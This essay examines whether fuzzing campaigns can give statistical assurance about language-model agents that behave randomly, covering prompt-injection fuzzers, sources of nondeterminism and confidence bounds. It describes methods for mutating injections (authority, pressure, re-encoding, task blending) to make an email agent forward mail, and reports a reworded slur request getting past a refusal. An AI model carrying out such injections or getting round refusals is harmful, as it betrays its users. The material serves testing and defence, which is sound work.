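# Can fuzzing give assurance when the model behaves randomly? Repeated runs, held-out mutation families and the measurement of generalisation

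## What does fuzzing a language-model system involve, and what would assurance mean?

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer generates many inputs, runs the system on each one, and records the failures. It requires little knowledge of how the system works inside and few resources per test. Large software companies, including Google and Microsoft, routinely use it to find security holes. In the last few years, researchers have also applied it to large language models, which write replies to the text they receive, and to agents, which combine a language model with tools for actions such as sending email, reading files and opening web pages.

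Fuzzing a language model differs from fuzzing ordinary software in two ways. The model may respond differently to the same input on two occasions, so passing a test once is weaker evidence. Attackers also keep inventing kinds of input that the tester's fuzzer never produced. Both facts limit what a company about to release an agent can conclude about the agent's safety from a long fuzzing campaign with few or no failures.

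### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing is named after a small program called fuzz. One of its makers had logged on to his workstation over a telephone line during a storm and noticed that stray characters on the line were crashing basic programs. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes the experiment that followed. Scripts fed random characters from fuzz to 88 utility programs, such as editors, compilers and mail programs, across seven versions of the Unix operating system. Between 24% and 33% of the programs crashed or hung, depending on the version. The judge, meaning the check that decides whether a run failed, was simple. After each run, the script looked for a core file, the memory dump that Unix leaves behind after a crash. A program that ended normally passed, whatever its output.

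Later fuzzers mostly mutate existing inputs instead of producing pure noise, and they learn from each run, which makes the procedure a loop. Yu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *PROMPTFUZZ*, set out its steps for a tester who cannot see inside the system, and applied them to language models with few changes:

1. The tester collects seed inputs: old attacks, templates, finds from earlier campaigns.
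2. The fuzzer selects one seed from the pool, at random or by a rule that favours seeds with a good record.
3. It mutates the seed into a new input. For a file format this may mean flipping bits. For a prompt, a second language model rewrites the text, because flipped bits would leave gibberish.
4. The system under test runs on the new input.
5. The judge (a program, another model or a person) decides whether the run failed.
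6. The result feeds back into the pool. An input that caused a failure, or at least some behaviour not seen before, becomes a seed, and the loop returns to selection.

Feedback is the part of conventional fuzzing that transfers least well to language models. Fuzzers for ordinary software usually track branch coverage, the set of branches in the code that some input has reached so far. An input that reaches a new branch has probably caused new behaviour, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. Branch coverage is a poor signal for an agent because, as Zhang, Kang and colleagues point out in *VeriGrey* (2026), the surrounding code takes the same path whether the agent reads a file or changes it. Their fuzzer instead records the sequence of tools that the agent calls, and keeps an input when the sequence is new. They report that it outperformed a black-box fuzzer by 33% at finding vulnerabilities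 in an agent built on GPT-4.1, and that it was clearly less effective with the feedback switched off.

### Prompt injection, and a fuzzer that looks for it

Much of the fuzzing of agents tests for prompt injection, in which somebody places text in the data that the model reads (a web page, a product review, an email) to try to make it follow their instructions instead of the user's. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and nothing forces it to keep the two apart. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) cites a real example, CVE-2025-32711, a vulnerability notice that Microsoft issued for an injection arriving by email.

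AgentVigil, a fuzzer built to find such injections, illustrates the loop. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTVIGIL*, ran it against an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistant tasks. The attacker cannot see inside the agent and learns only whether an attack worked. The seeds were injection templates from earlier research and the web, with gaps for the user's task and the attacker's goal. To select a prompt to mutate, AgentVigil keeps a family tree of all its prompts and scores each by its past success plus a bonus that shrinks the more often it has been picked, so that the fuzzer also tries neglected branches. A small helper model then shortens, expands or rephrases the chosen prompt, crosses it with another, or writes a new one in the same style with different content. After the agent runs, AgentDojo inspects the simulated environment to judge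 whether the attack worked, for instance by checking whether an email was sent. The feedback score combines the share of tasks on which the new prompt worked with a bonus for tasks that earlier prompts had failed to break.

After ten iterations of three new prompts each, AgentVigil's success rate on 142 attack scenarios reached 71%, compared with 38% for the handwritten attacks that come with AgentDojo. AgentVigil's starting templates alone reached 63%, so most of the improvement came from better seeds, and the loop added eight percentage points. When Wang and colleagues started the loop from AgentDojo's handwritten attacks, the rate levelled off after about four iterations. The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the approach still works on later ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the personal assistant OpenClaw running on Claude Opus 4.6 and found working variants for nine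 out of ten malicious add-ons.

### An email assistant with one firm rule

Suppose a company has an email assistant that summarises a user's inbox, answers customers and can forward messages, but must never forward mail to outsiders. In one run of a test of this rule, the tester plants a message containing an injection in a test mailbox and asks the assistant to summarise the new mail. A program then searches the log of outgoing mail for outside addresses. Any mail to an outsider counts as a failure, because the tester asked only for a summary.

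The LLMail-Inject contest worked much like this. Its 839 participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated assistant send a message it should not send, and a program checked whether the assistant had called its mail tool with the specified recipient and content.

The imaginary tester's fuzzer has eight mutation families, each a group of changes that share one mechanism:

- paraphrase, which keeps the request and changes the words
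- translation into another language
- re-encoding, which writes the same text in different characters
- formatting, which lays the request out as a table, a form or code
- authority, which attributes the request to someone entitled to make it
- pressure, which appeals to urgency or sympathy
- dilution, which buries the request in a long and innocent message
- task blending, which presents the forwarding as a step in the work that the user asked for

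Several of these have real counterparts. Authority, social pressure and obfuscation are among the twelve families that Abdelnabi and colleagues derived from successful contest entries, and task blending is the main idea behind VeriGrey's mutations.

### A crash recurs, a model failure has a rate

When fuzz crashed a Unix utility, the script saved the input together with the core file. The tester could also fix the random seed, the random-number generator's starting value, to produce the same stream of characters again. A programmer could therefore replay the input to reproduce the crash, repair the fault, and replay the input to check the repair. A single crash was enough to demonstrate a fault, and if the repaired program then handled the same input without crashing, that was good evidence that the repair had worked. There were exceptions, such as a crash in the editor emacs that depended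 on timing. Emacs dumped core if a particular control character arrived during the brief interval when it was preparing to suspend itself.

With the email assistant, the exception is normal. Each input has a failure rate, anywhere between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a run on it sends mail to an outsider. If a planted message has a failure rate of 5%, nineteen in twenty replays will, on average, show nothing wrong. Repairs are also hard to confirm, because a message that failed before a change to the assistant's instructions may pass afterwards by luck.

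Some model failures recur reliably. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request for ethnic slurs but answered a reworded version, and answered it again in all four repetitions. Four out of four still leaves the success rate fairly uncertain, because a prompt that works 60% of the time would produce the same result in about 13% of cases.

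### Three reasons to test

People test for three purposes, and a campaign that serves one of them well may be useless for another.

Someone who wants to find failures can use any method that finds them, and bias helps. AgentVigil, for example, favours prompts that have already worked. Its 71% success rate therefore describes the best prompts the search could produce, and does not measure what share of all injections would succeed.

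Detecting regressions requires rerunning the same inputs rather than searching for new ones. The email team stores the messages that once made the assistant fail and reruns them after every change. If the messages also varied, a difference in the results could come from them instead of from the change.

To bound the chance of future failure, the tester has to specify the source of the inputs, sample from it without favouring promising ones, and count every run, including the passes. Only testing for this purpose gives assurance, because only its results apply to runs that have not happened yet.

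In practice, people often treat a search as assurance. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a company whose fuzzer was used in the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk (the probability that the next generated input reveals a failure not yet found) was acceptable. The individual security researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Academic testers have tended to be more cautious. Miller and colleagues wrote that they could not estimate how many bugs remained in a given program. Moshood and colleagues label a safety claim that survived their search "no counterexample observed" and do not treat this as verification.

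### What an assurance claim has to state

An assurance claim states that a failure rate lies below some limit, for a stated system, input distribution, number of attempts and confidence. For the email assistant it might run: if version 4.2 of the assistant receives one injection, drawn at random from the eight families in equal shares, the probability that it forwards mail to an outsider is below 1%, with 95% confidence. In symbols, let $p_k(S, D)$ be the probability that system $S$ fails at least once in $k$ attempts with inputs from distribution $D$. The claim is then

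$$p_k(S, D) < L \quad \text{with confidence } 1 - \alpha,$$

and in the example $k = 1$, $L = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. The confidence describes the procedure: a tester who derives such bounds over and over will state a false one at most 5% of the time. How many runs that takes is a matter of confidence bounds.

AgentVigil's results show why a failure rate should be reported for a specific version of a system, including its model, instructions, tools and filters. The best prompts from the campaign against the o3-mini agent succeeded in 71% of the scenarios on that agent, but in 22% when GPT-4o ran the agent and 3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding an injection detector to the o3-mini agent cut the success rate from 71% to 25%.

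On the same 142 scenarios, the o3-mini agent fails 38% of the time against handwritten injections and 71% of the time against AgentVigil's. Neither figure is the agent's overall failure rate, because a failure rate is defined only for a given distribution of inputs.

The number of attempts is easier to overlook. Wang and colleagues computed the success rate of their selected prompts over the union of five, so a scenario presumably counts as broken when any one of the five works. The 71% is therefore not a per-message rate, and a single prompt would do no better and probably worse. The company could make the opposite mistake with its email assistant if it relied on a low per-message rate, because an outsider who sends a hundred messages may still succeed.

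No test result could contradict a claim that lacks the limit, such as "robust to prompt injection". The confidence is needed to distinguish zero failures in ten runs from zero in ten thousand, since the observed failure rate is 0% in both cases.

Böhme notes that a statistical guarantee covers only the failures that the judge can detect. For example, the search of the mail log would miss an assistant that pasted a confidential message into a calendar invitation.

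### Dijkstra's remark

The best-known objection to drawing assurance from tests predates fuzzing. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all $2^{54}$ multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a negligible fraction of them and may miss entire classes of critical cases. Yet every product has to be right, because nobody knows in advance which few multiplications the machine will have to perform.

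Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and to reason from its structure. Where that is possible, it gives stronger assurance than any measured failure rate. If the company could block all outside addresses in the assistant's mail tool, it should do so and rely on a few lines of code. But the same assistant answers customers, so the model has to decide what may be sent to whom.

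Testing can show that a function in ordinary software has no bugs if the tester can run every possible input, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes. This does not hold when the system behaves randomly, because an input that passes once may fail on another run.

Dijkstra, though, ruled out only using tests to show that no input fails, since any untested input could be a counterexample. An assurance claim is about how often failures occur among inputs from a stated source, and a random sample from that source is direct evidence of that rate. If a million random multiplications all came out right, they would not prove the multiplier correct, but one could say with 95% confidence that it gets fewer than about three in a million random pairs wrong. Böhme (2018) makes the same distinction in *STADS*. A program verifier that finishes without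 a counterexample gives a formal guarantee for all inputs. A fuzzer that has found no failures cannot give that guarantee, but he argues that it can support a bound on the probability that its next input exposes a failure.

Böhme quotes John Rushby's 1992 argument that testing software on some inputs gives little reason to trust it on others. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical behaviour is continuous, but software can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs. The argument seems right about inferring the behaviour of one input from that of its neighbour, but a bound on the proportion of failures doesn't rely on that inference. It does require that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones. This is a bigger problem for the email assistant than for the multiplier, because attackers search for messages that the assistant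 gets wrong, while nobody searches for pairs of numbers that the circuit gets wrong. A bound on injections from eight families therefore gives no guarantee about a ninth.

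## Why does the same input pass on one run and fail on the next?

A tester sends the email assistant the same planted message twice. On the first run it summarises the inbox, and on the second it forwards a message to an outsider. The cause could be anything from a random number used in choosing a word to an unannounced update by the model's provider. The tester can keep some of these factors constant, but users will encounter several of them, so removing them makes the test less like real use.

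### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score $z_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

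*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, respectively. The agent denies the request in about 0.1% of draws at temperature 0.5, 1.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 2. If a denial counts as the failure, the same model with the same input fails roughly a hundred times as often at temperature 2 as at temperature 0.5.

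Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. In top-p sampling, the software keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In the toy example at temperature 1, a cut-off of 0.95 keeps the first three tokens, which have 98% of the probability between them, and removes the denial. A tester using that cut-off would never see the failure, however many runs they made, while users of a product without it would see the failure about once in fifty times. An assurance claim about version 4.2 of the assistant therefore has to cover its sampling settings as well as its instructions and tools.

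The model's random draws depend on a seed, as the fuzz program's did. If the tester fixes the seed and nothing else changes, the model gives exactly the same reply each time.

### Why replies still vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but replies still vary. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software instead takes the highest-scoring token at every step, which is known as greedy decoding. This uses no random numbers, so the random seed has no effect, as *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) notes of its own test set-up.

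Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but if the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 0.1. A model's scores come from a great many such sums. The differences are usually minute, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can swap the tokens' order, and the rest of the reply continues from a different word.

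Researchers disagree about why the order of the additions changes between two runs of the same input. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics chip. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this kind of explanation, because multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on such a chip gives identical results to the last bit. The lab attributes the change to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on the traffic, and its routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests would produce the same replies, but no user can see or control what the others send.

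The lab then asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation, at least on that set-up. The deterministic routines are slower. In a separate test, the default software took 26 seconds and the best deterministic version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for serving language models. A company that runs its own model can therefore remove this source of variation,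 but a customer of a hosted model usually depends on the provider to do it.

Changing the batch size sometimes changes the reply. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared one prompt run alone with the same prompt in four different batches, only the batch of eight gave a different reply, starting at the 58th token. Hardware also matters. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the combinations, equivalent to fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. For the two models that do not write out long chains of reasoning, the standard deviation was below two points. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation.

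*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that regression suites and model judges commonly rely on greedy decoding to give the same output every time. The email assistant could pass a test with a planted message at night, when the server is idle, and fail the same test at noon, if its decision to forward depends on two nearly equal scores.

### Does a failure rate of 5.5% at temperature zero show randomness?

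Replies to the same input can differ and still get the same verdict. For example, all 1,000 replies give an acceptable answer to the question of where Feynman was born. To measure how often the same input passes on one run and fails on another, a tester has to repeat inputs and judge every reply.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from the stress testing of electronics. The method sends each prompt to a model many times under fixed settings and counts the replies that a judge labels unsafe or incoherent. In a first experiment with a small model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, the average failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at temperature 0.7 and 7.6% at temperature 1.

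The 5.5% failure rate at temperature zero is an average over prompts, so it doesn't show that behaviour is non-deterministic, though Broadwater takes the failures as a sign of this. With 200 prompts, the average would be 5.5% without any randomness if eleven prompts failed every time and the rest never did. The average would be the same if every prompt failed in 5.5% of its runs. Comparing pairs of runs on the same prompt would distinguish these cases, because the two verdicts would never differ in the first but would differ about 10% of the time in the second ($2 \times 0.055 \times 0.945 \approx 0.10$). Broadwater does not break the 5.5% down in this way. The average is already above zero with one run per prompt, but that would be true in both cases.

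In a second, more informative experiment, Broadwater (2026), *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models, running each prompt three times at temperature zero. About 14.4% of all runs failed, and 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures. If the remaining 18.3% had failed all three times, 18.3% of runs would have failed, so some combinations must have both passed and failed. The two figures imply that between 6% and 12% of all combinations gave mixed results and between 7% and 12% failed every time. Combinations that failed intermittently and those that failed consistently were therefore broadly similar in number.

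The repeated runs also suggest that the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next. For every model, fewer prompts passed every run when sampled up to 100 times than when run three times. At a fixed temperature, this could not happen if every prompt either always passed or always failed. Some of the variation may come from the judge, though, which was also a language model and had to distinguish clear refusals from evasive ones.

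Temperature 0 was not always the safest setting. The failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Greedy decoding is known to produce repetitive output, which may explain why most of the model's failures at temperature 0 were incoherent text. A test at temperature 0 can therefore overstate or understate the failure rate of a product that runs at another temperature.

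### Tools, environment and diverging paths

An agent also takes in material that the tester did not write. New mail may arrive, a web page may change, or a database may time out. The agent may also add notes from earlier conversations to the model's input, in which case the second run doesn't have the same input at all. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing this material with snapshots, simulated tools or recorded tool outputs. The email team could restore the same test mailbox and clock before every run. Recordings are less useful than a simulated mailbox because they only contain responses to the requests made in the recorded run.

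The agent may well make different requests on the next run, because small differences compound. At each step, the model's output becomes a tool call, and the tool's result becomes part of the model's next input. A changed token that might alter only a phrase in a chatbot's reply may change whether the email assistant opens the planted message.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects tests with deliberately introduced faults. Its agents handle orders for a simulated shop and bookings for a simulated airline, and the faults give them false information through their tools. With one fault, the tool reports that it has changed a booking when it hasn't, which an agent can discover by reading the booking again. The paper describes two runs with this fault. In one, the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed and only afterwards reads the booking. In the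 other, it reads the unchanged booking first and then makes the same claim. A judge that checks only the claim would fail both runs, but only in the second did the agent disregard evidence it already had.

The study comprises 1,191 runs with a fault, and three of its five agent configurations ran each case three times. Two of those three configurations ran at temperature zero. He and colleagues recorded whether the contrary evidence reached the agent before it first used the affected information, afterwards, or never. The result differed between runs in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, even though the fault and the configuration were the same. More cases can probably vary, because three runs easily miss a rare deviation. If one run in twenty differs, three runs have only about a 14% chance of including such a run.

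The evidence condition changed in the 11 groups, but the verdict may not have changed in all of them. The two are related, however. When the fault concerned the details of an ordered item, agents relied on the false information in 15 of the 25 runs where they had the contrary evidence beforehand, and in 32 of the 33 where it came too late. He et al. treat this comparison as descriptive because the two sets of runs may differ in other ways.

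They also found that a minor detail of the test set-up could decide which course the agents took. Removing a cue to reread the booking reduced the number of runs in which the evidence arrived in time from 54 of 115 to none, and raised the number in which the agent relied on the false report from 76 to all 115.

### The fuzzer's own random seed

Two fuzzing campaigns could produce different results even with a repeatable assistant, because the fuzzer selects and mutates its inputs at random. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues encountered this in *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) when they adapted Go-Explore to look for prompt injections. Go-Explore is a search algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. They ran the search 28 times in total, for no more than three minutes each, against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model.

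Ten of these runs compared two rules for deciding whether a situation is new, one based only on the names of the tools that the agent called and one based on the full details. Each rule ran once with each of five random seeds and produced the following numbers of findings:

| Random seed | 42 | 123 | 456 | 789 | 1337 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
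| Full details | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

Both rules average exactly 1.75 when random seed 42 is excluded. Somebody who had tried only that seed would have concluded that the second rule finds eight times as much as the first. Bhatt and colleagues also estimate that 70% to 90% of the findings in their experiments were false alarms.

The study attributes the spread to the random seed, but its design cannot establish this. The model ran at temperature 0.7, and each combination of rule and random seed ran only once, so the effects of the fuzzer's random choices cannot be separated from those of the model's. Repeating each random seed several times would have made this possible. In another of the study's experiments, three agents with the same random seed produced 7, 0 and 0 findings, which suggests that much of the spread has some other source. Although the study is small and its model is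 old, it does show that a single campaign can be badly misleading about how good a fuzzer is.

Fixing the fuzzer's random seed doesn't necessarily make a campaign repeatable either. A fuzzer like AgentVigil chooses its next prompt based on how well earlier prompts worked. Once the agent responds differently to one of them, the fuzzer's pool of prompts changes, and the same random numbers select different prompts. A tester who wants to replay an input should store the input itself.

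### Silent changes to a hosted model

A provider can change the model, its filters or the software that serves it without changing the model name that customers use. Other sources of variation scatter the results of individual runs around a failure rate, but an update can change the rate itself. This is worse for the tester, because even a thousand runs from last month may not give a good estimate of the current rate.

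Hydari and Iqbal list the model version among the conditions that a random seed usually cannot control in a managed service. Using a dated version helps, as Bhatt and colleagues did with the July 2024 release of GPT-4o-mini, but it does not fix the hardware or the batches. Broadwater's method does not account for gradual change and treats version updates as a reason to repeat the tests. If an update is unannounced, testers won't know to repeat them. The email team could rerun a few dozen stored messages every day and watch for a shift. Messages that fail about half the time would be more useful for this than messages that have always passed, because their failure rates can visibly rise or fall.

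### What a tester can fix, and what one random seed shows

| Source of variation | Can the tester fix it? | What happens in use |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Yes, if the provider accepts a random seed or temperature zero | A fresh draw for every reply |
| Batch-dependent arithmetic | On the company's own servers, at some cost in speed | Batches change with the traffic |
| Tools and environment | Largely, with a simulated mailbox and clock | Mail and web pages change |
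| The fuzzer's choices | Yes, by storing the inputs | Attackers choose the inputs |
| Changes to a hosted model | Partly, with a dated version | The provider may change the system |

Even on the company's own servers, fixing the random seed may not make runs repeatable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding differences shift the token probabilities, so they may matter above temperature zero too. With shifted probabilities, the same random number can select a different token.

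Suppose, though, that the tester has everything under control and can replay any run exactly. Let $f(x, r)$ be 1 if the assistant fails on input $x$ with random seed $r$, and 0 if it passes. The failure rate of the input is the probability of a failure over all the random seeds that might occur in use:

$$p(x) = \Pr_r\,[\,f(x, r) = 1\,].$$

A tester who uses only one random seed, $r_0$, learns only $f(x, r_0)$. If a planted message has a failure rate of 5%, the chosen seed has a 95% chance of producing a pass, and a thousand runs with that seed will then all pass. The repeated runs add no information beyond the first, and users' runs will use other seeds.

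A fixed random seed is useful for debugging because the team can replay a failure and see which step led to it. It is less useful for checking the repair, because new instructions change the probabilities, so the assistant may take different steps even with the same random numbers.

The company could also make the product deterministic by setting the temperature to zero and using arithmetic that does not depend on the batch. One run would then show whether the product passes or fails on one exact message in one exact mailbox. But the company could not try every input, as with Dijkstra's multiplier, and an attacker who found a message that worked could rely on it to work again under the same conditions.

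*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether and in favour of studying the distribution of outputs. This seems too strong as a general rule for building products, but it is the right approach for measuring a product that samples its replies. Testers should keep the product's sampling settings, use a new random seed for every run, and record each seed so that they can replay failures. Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend several sampled runs with error bars when there is enough computing power. Testers should also spread the runs over different times of day. Broadwater cautions that repeated replies may be correlated because they share serving conditions, and a thousand runs in one quiet hour would provide little evidence of how the assistant behaves under heavy load.

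## How many runs does a conclusion need?

If the email assistant runs on one planted message 300 times, with a new random seed each time, and never forwards mail to an outsider, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on that message is below 1%. After ten runs without a failure, the tester can say only that the rate is below about 26%. Both figures hold when the runs are independent and the tester fixed their number in advance. Fuzzing campaigns often break both conditions, because testers repeat inputs and stop when the results look good.

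### One message as a coin

Think of the planted message as a coin that comes up "failure" with an unknown probability $p$. The number of failures $X$ in $n$ independent runs then follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr[X = x] = \binom{n}{x} p^x (1-p)^{n-x}.$$

The probability of no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. A message with a failure rate of 5% passes ten runs in a row about 60% of the time, so ten clean runs are hardly evidence against that rate. It passes 100 runs in a row only 0.6% of the time. After $n$ clean runs, the tester can rule out every value of $p$ that would have produced such a result less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives the 95% upper bound

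$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It also gives the figure of three in a million for Dijkstra's multiplier.

| Clean runs | Upper bound, one-sided | 3/n | Upper end of a two-sided interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 3.62% |
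| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.22% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934), which also covers campaigns with failures. After $x$ failures, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $x$ or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%. A two-sided interval also has a lower limit and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is higher. An assurance claim only needs the upper limit, but a tester should say whether it comes from a one-sided or two-sided interval.

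Supporting a 1% limit on the failure rate takes 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. The assistant's true failure rate must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.5%, the assistant gets through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and even at 0.1% it does so 74% of the time.

The number of prompts needed grows in inverse proportion to the limit set on the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 95% confidence requires 2,995 prompts without a failure for a limit of 0.1%, and about 300,000 for a limit of 0.001%. The largest of the eight test suites in that paper has 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely cited collection of 520 harmful requests, can support a limit of 0.57%, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.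 Kaur argues that such suites are adequate for common failures but far too small for rare ones, and that developers should publish the upper limit on the failure rate instead of reporting only that they found zero failures.

The runs don't all have to use the same message. If every run uses a new injection, drawn at random from the eight families in equal shares, the results are still independent draws with one overall failure rate, however much the injections differ. The 299 clean runs would therefore support the example claim about version 4.2. This reasoning does not apply to a fuzzer that chooses each input based on the previous result. Kaur counts an expert's hundred probes, each based on the one before, as one trial.

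### Error bars for small samples

Many evaluations of language models come without any error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to compute them, treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. For results that are either pass or fail, with an observed failure rate $\hat p$, Miller's basic 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\hat p (1 - \hat p)/n}.$$

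The normal-approximation confidence interval for a failure rate relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. If ten runs produce no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, wrongly implying that the assistant never fails.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, and counted how often the interval contained the known true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. The 92.5% is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the formula is much worse at the low rates that matter for safety. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of campaigns with 100 runs show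 no failures and report an interval of zero width, so the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide and recommend either the classical Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. For an assurance claim, the extra width seems worth having. After 100 clean runs, the one-sided Wilson bound is 2.63%, compared with 2.95% for Clopper–Pearson. If the true rate were just above 2.63%, nearly 7% of campaigns would come out clean and lead to a false claim, more than the 5% the tester promised. The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely at the start, doesn't have this problem here. Its upper limit after $n$ clean runs is $1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, the same as the Clopper–Pearson limit after $n+1$ clean runs.

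### Many inputs, each run several times

Most testers run a fixed set of inputs several times each. Broadwater, for instance, collected 9,000 replies per model from 90 prompts in one comparison. Those replies provide much less information than 9,000 independent ones would, because replies to the same prompt tend to get the same verdict.

Suppose that the email team runs $N$ inputs $m$ times each, and that input $i$ has its own failure rate $p_i$. The results vary for two reasons. The inputs differ in how dangerous they are, which gives a variance between inputs of $\sigma_b^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p_i)$. Runs on the same input also differ, which gives an average variance within inputs of $\sigma_w^2 = \mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$. The share of the total that comes from differences between inputs is the intraclass correlation:

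$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

If every input has the same failure rate, $\rho$ is 0, and if each input either always passes or always fails, $\rho$ is 1. Broadwater's average failure rate of 5.5% at temperature zero is compatible with either extreme.

The variance of the overall observed failure rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nm} = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{Nm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

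The fraction on the right is the variance that $Nm$ independent runs would give. The term in square brackets, known in survey research as the design effect, is the factor by which repetition inflates that variance. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. With 50 inputs, 20 runs each and $\rho = 0.6$, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.6 = 12.4$, so the 1,000 runs are as informative as about 81 independent ones.

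| Runs on each of 50 inputs | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 63 |
| 5 | 250 | 74 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 81 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 83 |

An intraclass correlation of 0.6 is realistic for agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran two search agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools. The correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier ones. On FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that draw on several documents, it ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71 across models. These figures come from older models and are based on whether each answer was right or wrong, so the value for forwarded mail could be quite different, and the team should measure it.

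On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by ignoring the clustering of questions by passage. Miller also warns against computing a standard error from all the repeated answers as though they were separate questions. Mustahsan and colleagues print the formula that does this, then separate the two kinds of variance a page later.

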